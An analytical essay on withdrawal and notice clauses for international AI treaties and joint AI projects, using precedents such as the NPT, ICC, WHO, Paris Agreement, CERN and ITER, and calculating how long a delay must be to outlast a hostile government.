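The commentary on MIRI's draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same condition and 90 days' notice. The wording appeared earlier in Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets a member withdraw under the same condition on three months' notice, as quoted by Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), two of the treaty's negotiators. *Article XV*, a version of the MIRI clause on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the NPT sentence almost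 word for word.

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere already contained nearly the same sentence. The NPT's negotiators added a requirement that a withdrawing state also notify the UN Security Council and state which events had jeopardised its interests. MIRI's clause keeps the condition but drops the statement of reasons, and it requires notice to the treaty's own inspectorate. If a withdrawing state has to publish its reasons, the other members can respond to them or bargain over them. An AI treaty could easily restore the requirement.

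The formula spread through arms control treaties, but their notice periods vary widely. Finke lists three months in the Biological Weapons Convention, six in the 1991 treaty on reducing strategic arms and 12 in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### North Korea's one remaining day

Only North Korea has used Article X of the NPT. It gave notice on 12 March 1993, during a dispute over inspections of its nuclear sites, and its withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, it announced that it was suspending the withdrawal.

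On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving after all, effective the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993 and owed the other members no new notice, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). On 12 February the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared North Korea in further breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

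The board did not need to rule on North Korea's argument. The withdrawal took effect in January if the argument was valid, or in April if the country owed a new three months' notice. NPT members have not settled the question since. Finke notes that many do not recognise the withdrawal. The United States still considers North Korea to be violating the treaty.

The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a withdrawal notice but does not mention suspending one. If suspension were allowed, a state could give 12 months' notice, suspend it on the last day, then resume it ten years later and leave the next day, without the warning that the notice period was meant to give the other parties. Neither MIRI's draft nor Finke's proposal deals with this. Either could do so with one sentence stating that a suspended notice lapses and that the state must serve the whole period again if it still wants to leave.

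A full three months' notice would probably not have changed the outcome. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than three years after announcing its withdrawal, and in that time the other members could not agree on anything that would stop it. The sanctions that followed the test did not end the weapons programme either, and MIRI's drafters draw a similar lesson from them. For a treaty that restricts a technology, what the members are prepared to do during the notice period matters more than its length.

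### Why Finke proposes four months

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement capping the computing power for any training run. Members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which members could safely raise the cap. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

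The four months are based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-sized one is 12 months. A member that gave notice when construction started could resume unrestricted training in time to stay ahead.

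Finke bases the notice period on how long a departing member can safely wait, whereas most reasoning about notice periods considers how long the remaining members need to adjust. Four months is therefore a maximum, and it gives the others little warning if the departing member is the United States or China, which already have large data centres. Only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed have a notice period of four months or less. Finke accepts that the argument depends on members being unable to predict or prevent a build-up of chips elsewhere. If they could, the case for a short period would largely disappear.

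If no outside country could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because states have used such clauses controversially, as North Korea did, and because the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of the main naval powers from 1922, was relatively successful. But that treaty did have an exit clause. Any member could end it for everyone after about 14 years, with two years' notice and without giving a reason, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. The treaty is better evidence for a long minimum participation term than for omitting the withdrawal clause.

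If a treaty has no exit clause, a state might try to withdraw under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely trigger would be an outside country with a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But Article 62 requires the change to be unforeseen, and negotiators could hardly claim that if they had discussed this scenario and left the clause out because of it.

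The five-year limit is itself a way out, because a hostile government that takes office in the fourth year need only refuse to agree to new conditions or an extension. One ITER member can similarly block an extension of the ITER agreement. Finke also warns that AI companies confident that the term would not be renewed would spend the last part of it preparing to speed up.

### Three plans to build AI, and no exit clause

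Forethought modelled its proposed project on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Members would pay for the project, share its profits and need its approval to train a model above a set size on their own.

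The treaty text has no article on withdrawal, notice or a minimum participation term. The arrangement is "interim", and members must replace it by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. Until then, under the Vienna Convention's default rule, whether a member could withdraw would depend on the parties' intentions and the nature of the treaty. Shared investment and a ban on rival projects suggest that members meant to stay, while the word "interim" suggests that they had not yet decided. Members could add an exit clause by amendment, but that takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it. The United States could also block any attempt to enforce the treaty against itself.

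Forethought's proposal relies on hardware to keep members in the project. Data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Each founding member would hold part of the key, and at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The main target is the United States, which might otherwise seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. The accompanying treaty text does not include these measures.

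Under the treaty, countries outside the project would count as being "in good standing" if they did not train large models without permission. Countries in good standing would get a fraction of the profits and could buy access to some models, while other outsiders would lose all AI-related trade. A government that left only to save money could therefore keep some of the benefits, but one that left to build its own AGI could not.

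Petropoulos and colleagues come closest to proposing a minimum participation term. They estimate that their laboratory would cost €30 to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres, and note that AI chips last about four years on average. A member that committed only to the first three years could leave before the chips were first replaced. They therefore suggest taking inspiration from CERN's seven-year term, but do not say whether it should run from the laboratory's start or from the date each member joins.

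They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a public-private research body created by EU legislation, because it can start quickly. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But this legal form would weaken such a commitment, because a minimum term in EU legislation is easier to change than one in a treaty that every member has ratified. Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which are proposed as founding members, might take part through their association with EU research programmes. If so, a government could leave the laboratory by ending that association, as Britain left ITER by leaving Euratom.

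The plan covers expulsion in more detail than withdrawal. Members could suspend a state's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology and finally expel it, for example for passing on technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the laboratory. The expulsion rule would help the other members remove a disruptive state but, as at CERN, it could also let a hostile government leave faster than by withdrawing.

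Abecassis and colleagues do not discuss duration, notice or withdrawal, and they deliberately leave most of the design to the founding members. They do propose flexible participation, ranging from founding members to research partners, so a government with doubts might move to a looser tier instead of leaving.

People trying to persuade governments to join a project have an obvious reason to say little about leaving it. But if Helfer is right that states promise more when they know they can withdraw, this silence may lead governments to promise less.

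### What a leaver could take

A state that leaves ITER cannot take its magnets with it, but the weights of a model built by a joint AI project are much easier to take. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run and adapt the model without the project's help. The other members keep their own copies but cannot take back the departing state's copy.

How much a departing state could take with it would depend on how the project shared its models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an allied public-private project, describes two options. In the first, the project keeps the weights and users reach the model over the internet, so the project could cut off a departing state on the date its withdrawal took effect. In the second, the project securely transfers the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member state. The licensees can fine-tune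 the model and sell access to it at home. A treaty could require a departing state to delete its copy, but the other members would find it very hard to check that it had.

Giving members only internet access to the AI is safer for the project but less attractive to members. Abecassis and colleagues want a joint project because countries that rely on foreign AI are vulnerable if the provider restricts or ends the service. Members with only internet access would be vulnerable to their partners in the same way. Governments are therefore likely to ask for their own copies, and each copy makes leaving easier.

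Know-how is even harder to keep within a project. Because AI companies protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, Abecassis and colleagues want the project's agreement to cover jointly developed secrets as well as patents. Petropoulos and colleagues see a benefit in scientists taking new techniques home to their own institutions. An exit clause could require a state to keep secrets after it left, but it could not prevent what returning engineers had learned from influencing their later work.

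When a member leaves, the chips stay where they are, which favours the countries that host them. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States, and Abecassis and colleagues would link centres that members already own or are planning. The EU's planned "gigafactories", for example, would each have more than 100,000 AI chips. A host that left would physically control the machines on its territory unless somebody else could switch them off. A member without a data centre would leave with only its copy of the weights, if it had one. The ITER agreement addressed a similar imbalance by forbidding its host to withdraw. None of the three plans for joint AI projects includes such a ban, and the United States would be unlikely to accept one.

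A country that left would lose its vote, its use of computing power in other countries and access to any model the project trained afterwards. Under Forethought's treaty, it would also lose members' right to buy the most advanced chips. None of the plans specifies whether it could keep its shares, sell them or recover its investment, or whether it would have to keep paying for data centres that other members had ordered relying on its promise.

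### How much changes in a notice year

How much a member loses by leaving depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a 12-month notice period. If a project's best model could do two days' work when a member gave notice, its best model could do 16 days' work by the time the member left.

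| Notice period | Example | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth if doubling took 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | Finke | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | MIRI's draft | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 24 months | CERN, for notice given on 1 January | 64 times | 8 times |

The last column is there because the pace of AI progress is disputed. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker where a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that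 data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths in real research, and that the length of task AI handles reliably at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart suggests.

Other evidence points to faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. Eightfold growth in a year is a reasonable estimate for tasks whose answers a computer can check, but it is probably too high for work that depends on judgement.

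At anything like this pace, a state that left with only a copy of the weights would be far behind its former partners within a year. That should do more to discourage small members from leaving than any debt they still owed. It would do much less to discourage a state with its own data centres and engineers, which could continue training from the copy.

The notice year is a problem for a joint AI project because the departing member can keep any model shared during it. The partners could stop sending new weights on the day of the notice and offer access over the internet instead. The departing government would then have less reason to keep paying, and might call the restriction a breach unless the treaty allowed it. A later government that revoked the notice would lose little, because the project could send it the latest weights within days. The WHO, by contrast, could not quickly rebuild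 the programmes it cut during the American notice year.

A treaty that restricts AI should slow progress, by an amount that depends on the restriction. Finke notes that a cap on computing power does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep producing stronger models from the same number of chips. Under such a cap, a withdrawing country with the same chips could train a more dangerous model at the end of its notice period than at the start. MIRI's draft would also ban much of the research behind those improvements. Its 12-month notice period is for removing chips, and that looks long enough, since the draft gives new members only 120 days to gather their chips into declared sites.

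## How long a delay would have to be

The drafts for AI treaties and joint AI projects either set no delay or set one for reasons unrelated to elections. A delay meant to keep a state in a project until a government hostile to it has left office has to be calculated differently. There are enough dates from past withdrawals to test such a calculation.

### Eleven notices compared

The table lists eleven notices of withdrawal by date. The clause column gives the minimum participation term, if there is one, and the notice period. The dates for the next American president assume that Donald Trump serves his full second term.

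| Member and treaty | Clause | Notice | Effective date | Next government takes office | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ILO | 2 years | November 1975 | November 1977 | 20 January 1977 | Over 9 months | Not revoked |
| The Gambia, ICC | 1 year | 10 November 2016 | 10 November 2017 | 19 January 2017 | +295 days | Revoked |
| Philippines, ICC | 1 year | 17 March 2018 | 17 March 2019 | 30 June 2022 | −1,201 days | Left |
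| United States, Paris (first) | 3 years + 1 year | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 20 January 2021 | −77 days | Left, rejoined after 107 days |
| United States, WHO (first) | 1 year | 6 July 2020 | 6 July 2021 | 20 January 2021 | +167 days | Revoked |
| Poland, Energy Charter Treaty | 5 years + 1 year | December 2022 | December 2023 | December 2023 | About 2 weeks | Not revoked |
| Britain, Energy Charter Treaty | 5 years + 1 year | April 2024 | April 2025 | July 2024 | Almost 10 months | Not revoked |
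| United States, WHO (second) | 1 year | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 20 January 2029 | −1,094 days | Left, though the WHO has not accepted it |
| United States, Paris (second) | 3 years + 1 year | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 20 January 2029 | −1,089 days | Left |
| Hungary, ICC | 1 year | 2 June 2025 | 2 June 2026 | 9 May 2026 | +24 days | Revoked with four days left |
| United States, climate convention | 3 years + 1 year | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | 20 January 2029 | −693 days | Pending |

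In six of the eleven cases, a new government took office before the effective date, and three of the six revoked the notice. The other three let the withdrawal go ahead. Jimmy Carter, for example, inherited Gerald Ford's notice to the ILO and did not revoke it, so the United States left more than nine months into his presidency.

The length of the delay a clause requires explains little of the difference. Notice periods of one year, with no minimum term, produced margins from −1,201 days to +295 days, depending on when in its term a government gave notice. Observers could often work out the result in advance. In 2020, for example, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that a new administration could retract the WHO notice, because the withdrawal would not take effect until July 2021.

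South Africa's 2016 notice of withdrawal from the ICC does not fit the table, because the same government that gave the notice revoked it after a court ordered it to. Treaty drafters cannot plan for such a ruling.

### The rule

Huikuri and Shim's measure of commitment starts on the day a state ratifies a treaty. To find out whether a treaty will outlast a hostile government, the count has to start on the day that government takes office. Five lengths of time then matter:

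- **L** is what remains of the minimum participation term on that day, or zero if the term has expired.
- **g** is the time the government takes before it is ready to give notice.
- **N** is the notice period.
- **T** is the time the government stays in office.
- **a** is the time the next government needs to revoke the notice.

The government can give notice once it is ready and the minimum term has ended, whichever comes later. Membership therefore ends at max(g, L) + N, where max(g, L) means the larger of the two. Subtracting T gives the margin:

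margin = max(g, L) + N − T

The next government can revoke the notice only if the margin is at least *a*. The table, in days, applies this rule to the four American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the WHO. For the first Paris withdrawal, *g* is the time until Trump's announcement on 1 June 2017.

| Withdrawal | g | L | N | T | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, first | 132 | 1,018 | 366 | 1,461 | −77 |
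| WHO, first | 1,263 | 0 | 365 | 1,461 | +167 |
| Paris, second | 7 | 0 | 365 | 1,461 | −1,089 |
| WHO, second | 2 | 0 | 365 | 1,461 | −1,094 |

The results match the actual dates. The first Paris result was due to the minimum term, and the first WHO result was due to the late notice.

A drafter controls L and N but not g, which was a week or less for both of Trump's notices in 2025. A future hostile government may be just as quick, so the safe assumption is that g is zero. The condition for a successful revocation then becomes:

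L + N ≥ T + a

Once the minimum term expires, L is also zero, so the notice period alone must be longer than the hostile government's whole time in office. For a one-term American president, that means four years plus the time the successor needs.

Joe Biden needed less than a day to revoke the first WHO notice, but the new governments of The Gambia and Hungary needed about three weeks. Hungary's revocation could easily have taken longer. According to AP's *Ministers take office in Hungary’s first non-Orbán government in 16 years* (2026), Péter Magyar had called on several officials appointed under Viktor Orbán to resign by 31 May. They included the president, who had to sign the law revoking the withdrawal and could have referred it to the Constitutional Court, and that court's chief justice. Magyar was also reorganising the ministries and trying to get the EU to release about €17 billion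 in frozen funds.

A new government may thus need the signature of someone it is trying to remove, at a time when it has more urgent work. Sixty days seems a reasonable allowance for *a*. That is about three times what Hungary and The Gambia needed, but an extra month or two matters little in a delay that lasts years. With that allowance, the delay for a one-term American president has to be at least four years and two months from the day the president takes office.

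### A project that starts in July 2027

Suppose the United States joins an international AI project whose treaty enters into force on 1 July 2027. A hostile president takes office on 20 January 2029, gives notice on the first permitted day and serves one four-year term. Under the Paris Agreement's terms, the president could give notice on 1 July 2030 and the United States would leave on 1 July 2031, about 19 months before the January 2033 inauguration. Under a minimum term of five years and a notice period of one year, it would leave on 1 July 2033, and the next president would have 162 days to revoke the notice.

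The table applies these and other terms to the project. The last two columns show the results if the hostile president takes office four or eight years later.

| Terms | Hostile president from January 2029 | From January 2033 | From January 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year's notice (ICC) | Exit 20 January 2030 (−1,096 days) | Exit 20 January 2034 (−1,096) | Exit 20 January 2038 (−1,096) |
| 3 years, then 1 year's notice (Paris) | Exit 1 July 2031 (−569) | Exit 20 January 2034 (−1,096) | Exit 20 January 2038 (−1,096) |
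| 5 years, then 1 year's notice (Energy Charter Treaty) | Exit 1 July 2033 (+162) | Exit 20 January 2034 (−1,096) | Exit 20 January 2038 (−1,096) |
| 7 years, then the year-end rule (CERN) | Cannot give notice | Exit 31 December 2035 (−386) | Exit 31 December 2038 (−751) |
| 10 years, then the year-end rule (ITER) | Cannot give notice | Cannot give notice | Exit 31 December 2038 (−751) |

A five-year minimum term with one year's notice would be enough to protect the project from a president who took office in 2029. The shortest minimum term that would work with one year's notice is about four years and nine months, which leaves the successor 60 days before the withdrawal takes effect. But the five-year term would expire in July 2032, so a president who took office in January 2033 could take the country out by January 2034. The clause would then delay withdrawal no longer than the ICC's, which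 requires one year's notice.

This is because a minimum term runs down while friendly governments are in office. If a hostile government takes office x years after the treaty starts, the minimum term and the notice period together must last at least x + T + a. For the project above, that is about 5.7 years if a hostile president takes office in 2029, 9.7 years if in 2033 and 13.7 years if in 2037. CERN's terms would give 8.5 years from July 2027, and ITER's would give 11.5.

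The starting date therefore matters almost as much as the length of the term. If the same project started on 1 January 2029, a president who took office 19 days later would face nearly the full minimum term, and a total of about four years and three months would be enough. Friendly governments would get the most protection by joining late in their own term, but a project that needs money to buy chips may not be able to wait.

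Members can also start a new term before the old one runs out, as CERN does when it sets a separate minimum term for each programme. Suppose a supportive American government joins a second round of data centres on 1 July 2032, again with a five-year term and one year's notice. A president who takes office in January 2033 cannot give notice until July 2037, after that presidential term ends. A joint AI project would have to decide on new rounds anyway, since AI chips last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues.

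The treaty would need CERN's rule that a member cannot escape a programme's minimum term by leaving the organisation. Renewal also depends on a government that supports the project being in office when the next round begins. If a president hostile to the project held office from 2029 to 2033, they would refuse to join the second round, and the protection would end with the first term. Renewable terms are still the most practical way to keep minimum terms working over decades, because no government has to promise more than about six years at a time.

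### How long a party keeps the White House

All these calculations assume that the hostile president serves one term and that a friendly one follows. American history since 1953, when Dwight Eisenhower became the first president subject to the two-term limit, gives a rough idea of how often the first assumption holds. Ten periods of one-party control of the White House have ended since then.

| Length | Periods | Ended within this length |
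|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Democrats 1977–81, Republicans 2017–21, Democrats 2021–25 | 3 of 10 |
| 8 years | Republicans 1953–61, Democrats 1961–69, Republicans 1969–77, Democrats 1993–2001, Republicans 2001–09, Democrats 2009–17 | 9 of 10 |
| 12 years | Republicans 1981–93 | 10 of 10 |

On this count, a delay slightly longer than four years would have outlasted three of the ten periods, and one slightly longer than eight years would have outlasted nine. A delay between those lengths would also have outlasted only three, because the White House changes hands only in January after a presidential election. If drafters cannot get eight years and two months, bargaining for six years instead of four years and two months would only give a successor more time to act.

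Ten periods is a small sample. If each were an independent draw from the same process, three short periods in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The process may also have changed over time, since only one of the first eight periods lasted four years, but both of the most recent ones did. If American politics has become more volatile, a delay of four years and two months is more useful than the count suggests.

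Starting the count in 1953 also makes longer delays look more effective. The Republicans held the White House for 12 years from 1921, and the Democrats held it for the next 20. If the count starts in 1921, three of 12 periods ended within four years and only nine of 12 within eight. The two-term limit is a good reason to leave out the 20-year period, but a party can still win three elections in a row with different candidates, as the Republicans did in the 1980s.

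A bigger weakness is that the figures treat a change of party as a change of policy. Carter, a Democrat, completed a withdrawal that a Republican had begun. A president may also disagree with a predecessor of the same party, which would make the hostile period shorter than the party's time in office. The figures are too pessimistic for a project that both parties supported at the start and only one president disliked. They are probably too optimistic for one that had become a party cause, because they assume that the other party always wants to return.

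### Several members and elections without fixed dates

Any member of a joint project may elect a hostile government. If each of n members has the same chance p of doing so in a given period, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the result for two invented values of p. ITER has seven members, and Forethought's proposed AI project would have nine founders.

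| Members | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 7 | 52% | 79% |
| 9 | 61% | 87% |

Nobody knows the true value of p for an AI project. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that states rarely leave international organisations and that exits have not become more common over time, so 10 per cent may be high for an ordinary organisation. But a project that gave its members strategic weight would be more likely to become a target in an election campaign.

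Members' risks of leaving are not independent either. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that exits peak around world wars and other upheavals, and that a powerful state's departure makes others more likely. When risks are correlated in this way, the chance that at least one member leaves is lower than in the table, but the chance that several leave at once is higher. A project can usually replace one-ninth of its budget, but it may not survive losing four members in the same year.

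With more members, each departure also removes a smaller share of the budget. If nine members pay equal shares and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving, the expected loss is 10 per cent of the budget, the same as with one member, but a total loss becomes very unlikely. This benefit disappears when one member dominates. The United States would dominate Forethought's project, which would depend mainly on American elections no matter how many other countries joined.

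A common notice period must be long enough for the member whose governments can stay in office longest. French and South Korean presidents serve five years and Philippine presidents six. If the successor is given two months to act, a project that included the Philippines would need a notice period of six years and two months, even though four years and two months would be enough for the United States. Drafters could instead give each member its own notice period, matched to its constitution. Members might see that as unequal treatment, although ITER goes further by forbidding its host to leave.

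In most parliamentary systems T is not fixed, and a hostile prime minister can influence it. In Britain, for example, an election must follow within weeks once a parliament has sat for five years, but the prime minister can call one earlier. Suppose a hostile prime minister takes office on 1 June 2030 and gives notice that day under a treaty with a notice period of four years and two months. The withdrawal takes effect on 1 August 2034. The prime minister can wait until the summer of 2035 to hold the election, when it is too late for a successor to revoke the notice. The prime minister could also call an early election while ahead in the polls and, by winning it, stay for up to five more years.

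Early elections can also help the treaty, because an unpopular coalition may collapse long before its term ends, but a drafter cannot rely on them. For a parliamentary member, the cautious choice for T is the longest time the law allows between elections, plus the time it takes to form a government. Forming a government can take a long time. After the Dutch election of March 2021, the parties needed 299 days to form a new cabinet, while the Hungarian parliament elected Magyar 27 days after the vote. Outgoing ministers usually stay on as caretakers in the meantime, and they may be unwilling to revoke a notice on which the parties disagree.

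### Clauses that do not run down

Three designs would keep working however old the treaty was.

The simplest option is a notice period longer than a government's term. For the United States, four years is not quite enough. If a president gave notice on 20 January 2029, the country would leave on 20 January 2033, the day of the next inauguration, and the new president would have a few hours at best to revoke the notice. A period of four years and two months would move the exit to 20 March 2033 and give the new president 59 days.

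No treaty in the table has a notice period close to this long. The longest is the ILO's two years, and Peacock and colleagues found notice periods of more than 12 months in only about 2 per cent of environmental agreements. Minimum terms of five years or more are much easier to find. Huikuri and Shim report initial terms in investment treaties ranging from five years to several decades. Governments seem far more willing to accept a long minimum term than a long notice period, even though only the notice period protects against withdrawal by a government elected in the treaty's tenth year.

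They have good reasons to be wary. A notice period of more than four years would also bind a friendly government that had discovered a serious fault in the project. It might encourage governments to give notice as a precaution as well. The general rule lets a state revoke a notice freely, so a cautious government could give notice in its first year and revoke it just before the withdrawal took effect if it decided to stay. If several members did this, the others would no longer know which notices to take seriously.

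A treaty could instead allow exit only on fixed dates, as the renewal windows in about a third of investment treaties do. The dates can follow an election calendar without a 12-year term. For example, withdrawal might take effect only on 1 April 2033 and every four years after that, with at least one year's notice. A president who took office in January 2029 could not take the country out of the treaty before April 2033, when a successor would have been in office for 71 days. A president who took office in January 2033 would have missed the notice deadline for that date and would have to wait until April 2037, when the next successor would also have been in office for 71 days.

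Such a clause does more than the five-year minimum term because it also works against every president after the one elected in 2028. The wait between notice and exit would vary from one year to almost five, depending on when a government gave notice. But, like a renewal window, the dates fit only one election calendar. A French president who took office in May 2032 would be about a month too late to give notice for the 2033 date. France could not then leave until 1 April 2037, about six weeks before the next French president took office. Letting each member name its own exit dates when it joined would solve the problem for countries with fixed terms, but not for Britain or Japan.

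The most direct design would tie the effective date to a national election. A clause could delay withdrawal until one year after notice or 90 days after the government formed following the next election takes office, whichever is later. That government would then have at least 90 days to revoke the notice in every member state, regardless of how long terms last. Hungary's new government would have had 90 days instead of 24, and Biden could have revoked the first Paris notice on his first day.

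None of the treaties in the table has a clause of this kind, and none of the common exit clauses in Huikuri and Shim's data depends on an election. The nearest treaty precedent is the Geneva Conventions' rule postponing a withdrawal until peace is concluded, which at least shows that states have accepted an effective date nobody can predict. Domestic law offers closer parallels. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after a House election. In Sweden, parliament normally has to adopt a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between.

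The clause would be difficult to draft. Autocracies may not hold meaningful elections, so it would need a maximum delay, perhaps six years, to avoid locking some members in forever. It would also have to define when a new government has been formed and whether a caretaker cabinet counts. A prime minister hostile to the treaty could call an early election right after giving notice. If the government won, it would leave sooner, but voters would have had a chance to decide, which seems consistent with the clause's purpose.

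The strongest objection to any delay that outlasts an election is that a party could win power after promising to leave, and its voters would then see the country stay for the whole term because an earlier government had signed the treaty. Opponents would call that undemocratic, and the resentment might help the party win again. Supporters can answer that voters elect governments on many issues at once and that a second election confirms the choice to leave. The same reasoning justifies Sweden's rule for its constitution, but it is harder to apply to a research project, where a mistake is easier to reverse and members pay every year. An election-linked clause would at least make the reason for the delay plain, whereas an unexplained notice period of fifty months would look like an attempt to trap members.

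### The cost of keeping an unwilling member

A long delay keeps a hostile government inside the project with its votes and its access. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) describe exit as a step states often take after methods such as debating, voting and making deals have failed. A government waiting four years to leave can still use all those methods, but it has less reason to use them constructively.

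Hungary under Orbán gives an idea of the harm this can do. It did not want to leave the European Union, but according to AP, Orbán upended the bloc by frequently vetoing key decisions, most recently on support for Ukraine. The EU could not expel Hungary. It froze about €17 billion of Hungary's EU funds, but over corruption and the rule of law, not the vetoes. Most members of a joint AI project would pay into it, so the others would have no comparable payments to withhold from an obstructive member, but they could restrict its access to models.

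Britain's delayed exit from the EU came closer to what a long notice period would create. When the government sought a second postponement in April 2019, the Conservative politician Jacob Rees-Mogg urged Britain to be as difficult as possible if a long extension kept it in the EU, for example by vetoing budget increases. Britain did not follow his advice, but it was still trying to negotiate an agreement with the other members, and a government with nothing left to negotiate might have been less restrained.

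Whether a longer delay is worthwhile depends on how much the others value the member and how likely a successor is to revoke the notice. Suppose the partners gain V from keeping the member and lose c for each year an unwilling member stays after giving notice. Lengthening the delay from one year to four years and two months adds a little over three years of that loss. If the chance of revocation is 30 per cent, the share of American party periods that ended within four years, the longer delay is worthwhile only if V is more than about ten times c. If only half of the successors wanted to stay, V would have to be about 20 times c.

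Extending the delay by another four years, to eight years and two months, would raise the chance from 30 to 90 per cent on the same count. This extension is worthwhile if V is at least about seven times c, so on these figures it compares better than the shorter one. The figures are too rough to settle the choice, however, and the formula assumes that c stays the same every year. An unwilling member could do more damage over time if the other members learned to avoid shared decisions or if each new model gave it more to take away.

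The delay costs the partners least when the departing member can do little harm during it. Rules that change the member's rights on the day it gives notice could keep c low:

- It could lose its vote on budgets and plans for the period after its exit but keep its vote on money it must still pay.
- It could lose any veto on new members, which ITER lets a departing state keep.
- It could lose access to new model weights, if the treaty allows this.
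- All these rights could return on the day a government revokes the notice.

The EU already has a rule like the first. Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a departing state does not take part in the other members' discussions or decisions about its withdrawal, though it keeps its vote on everything else. An AI project would have to restrict a departing member further, because the member's access to models could matter more than its vote. At the pace METR measured, a state kept in for four years would see several generations of models.

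Restrictions also give the departing government an excuse to stop paying. A mild suspension that leaves the state's researchers at work and its companies under contract would keep more people in that country interested in rejoining the treaty, but it would also leave the hostile government with more access to exploit. The longer the delay, the more carefully the drafters would have to weigh the risk of losing that support against the risk of exploitation.
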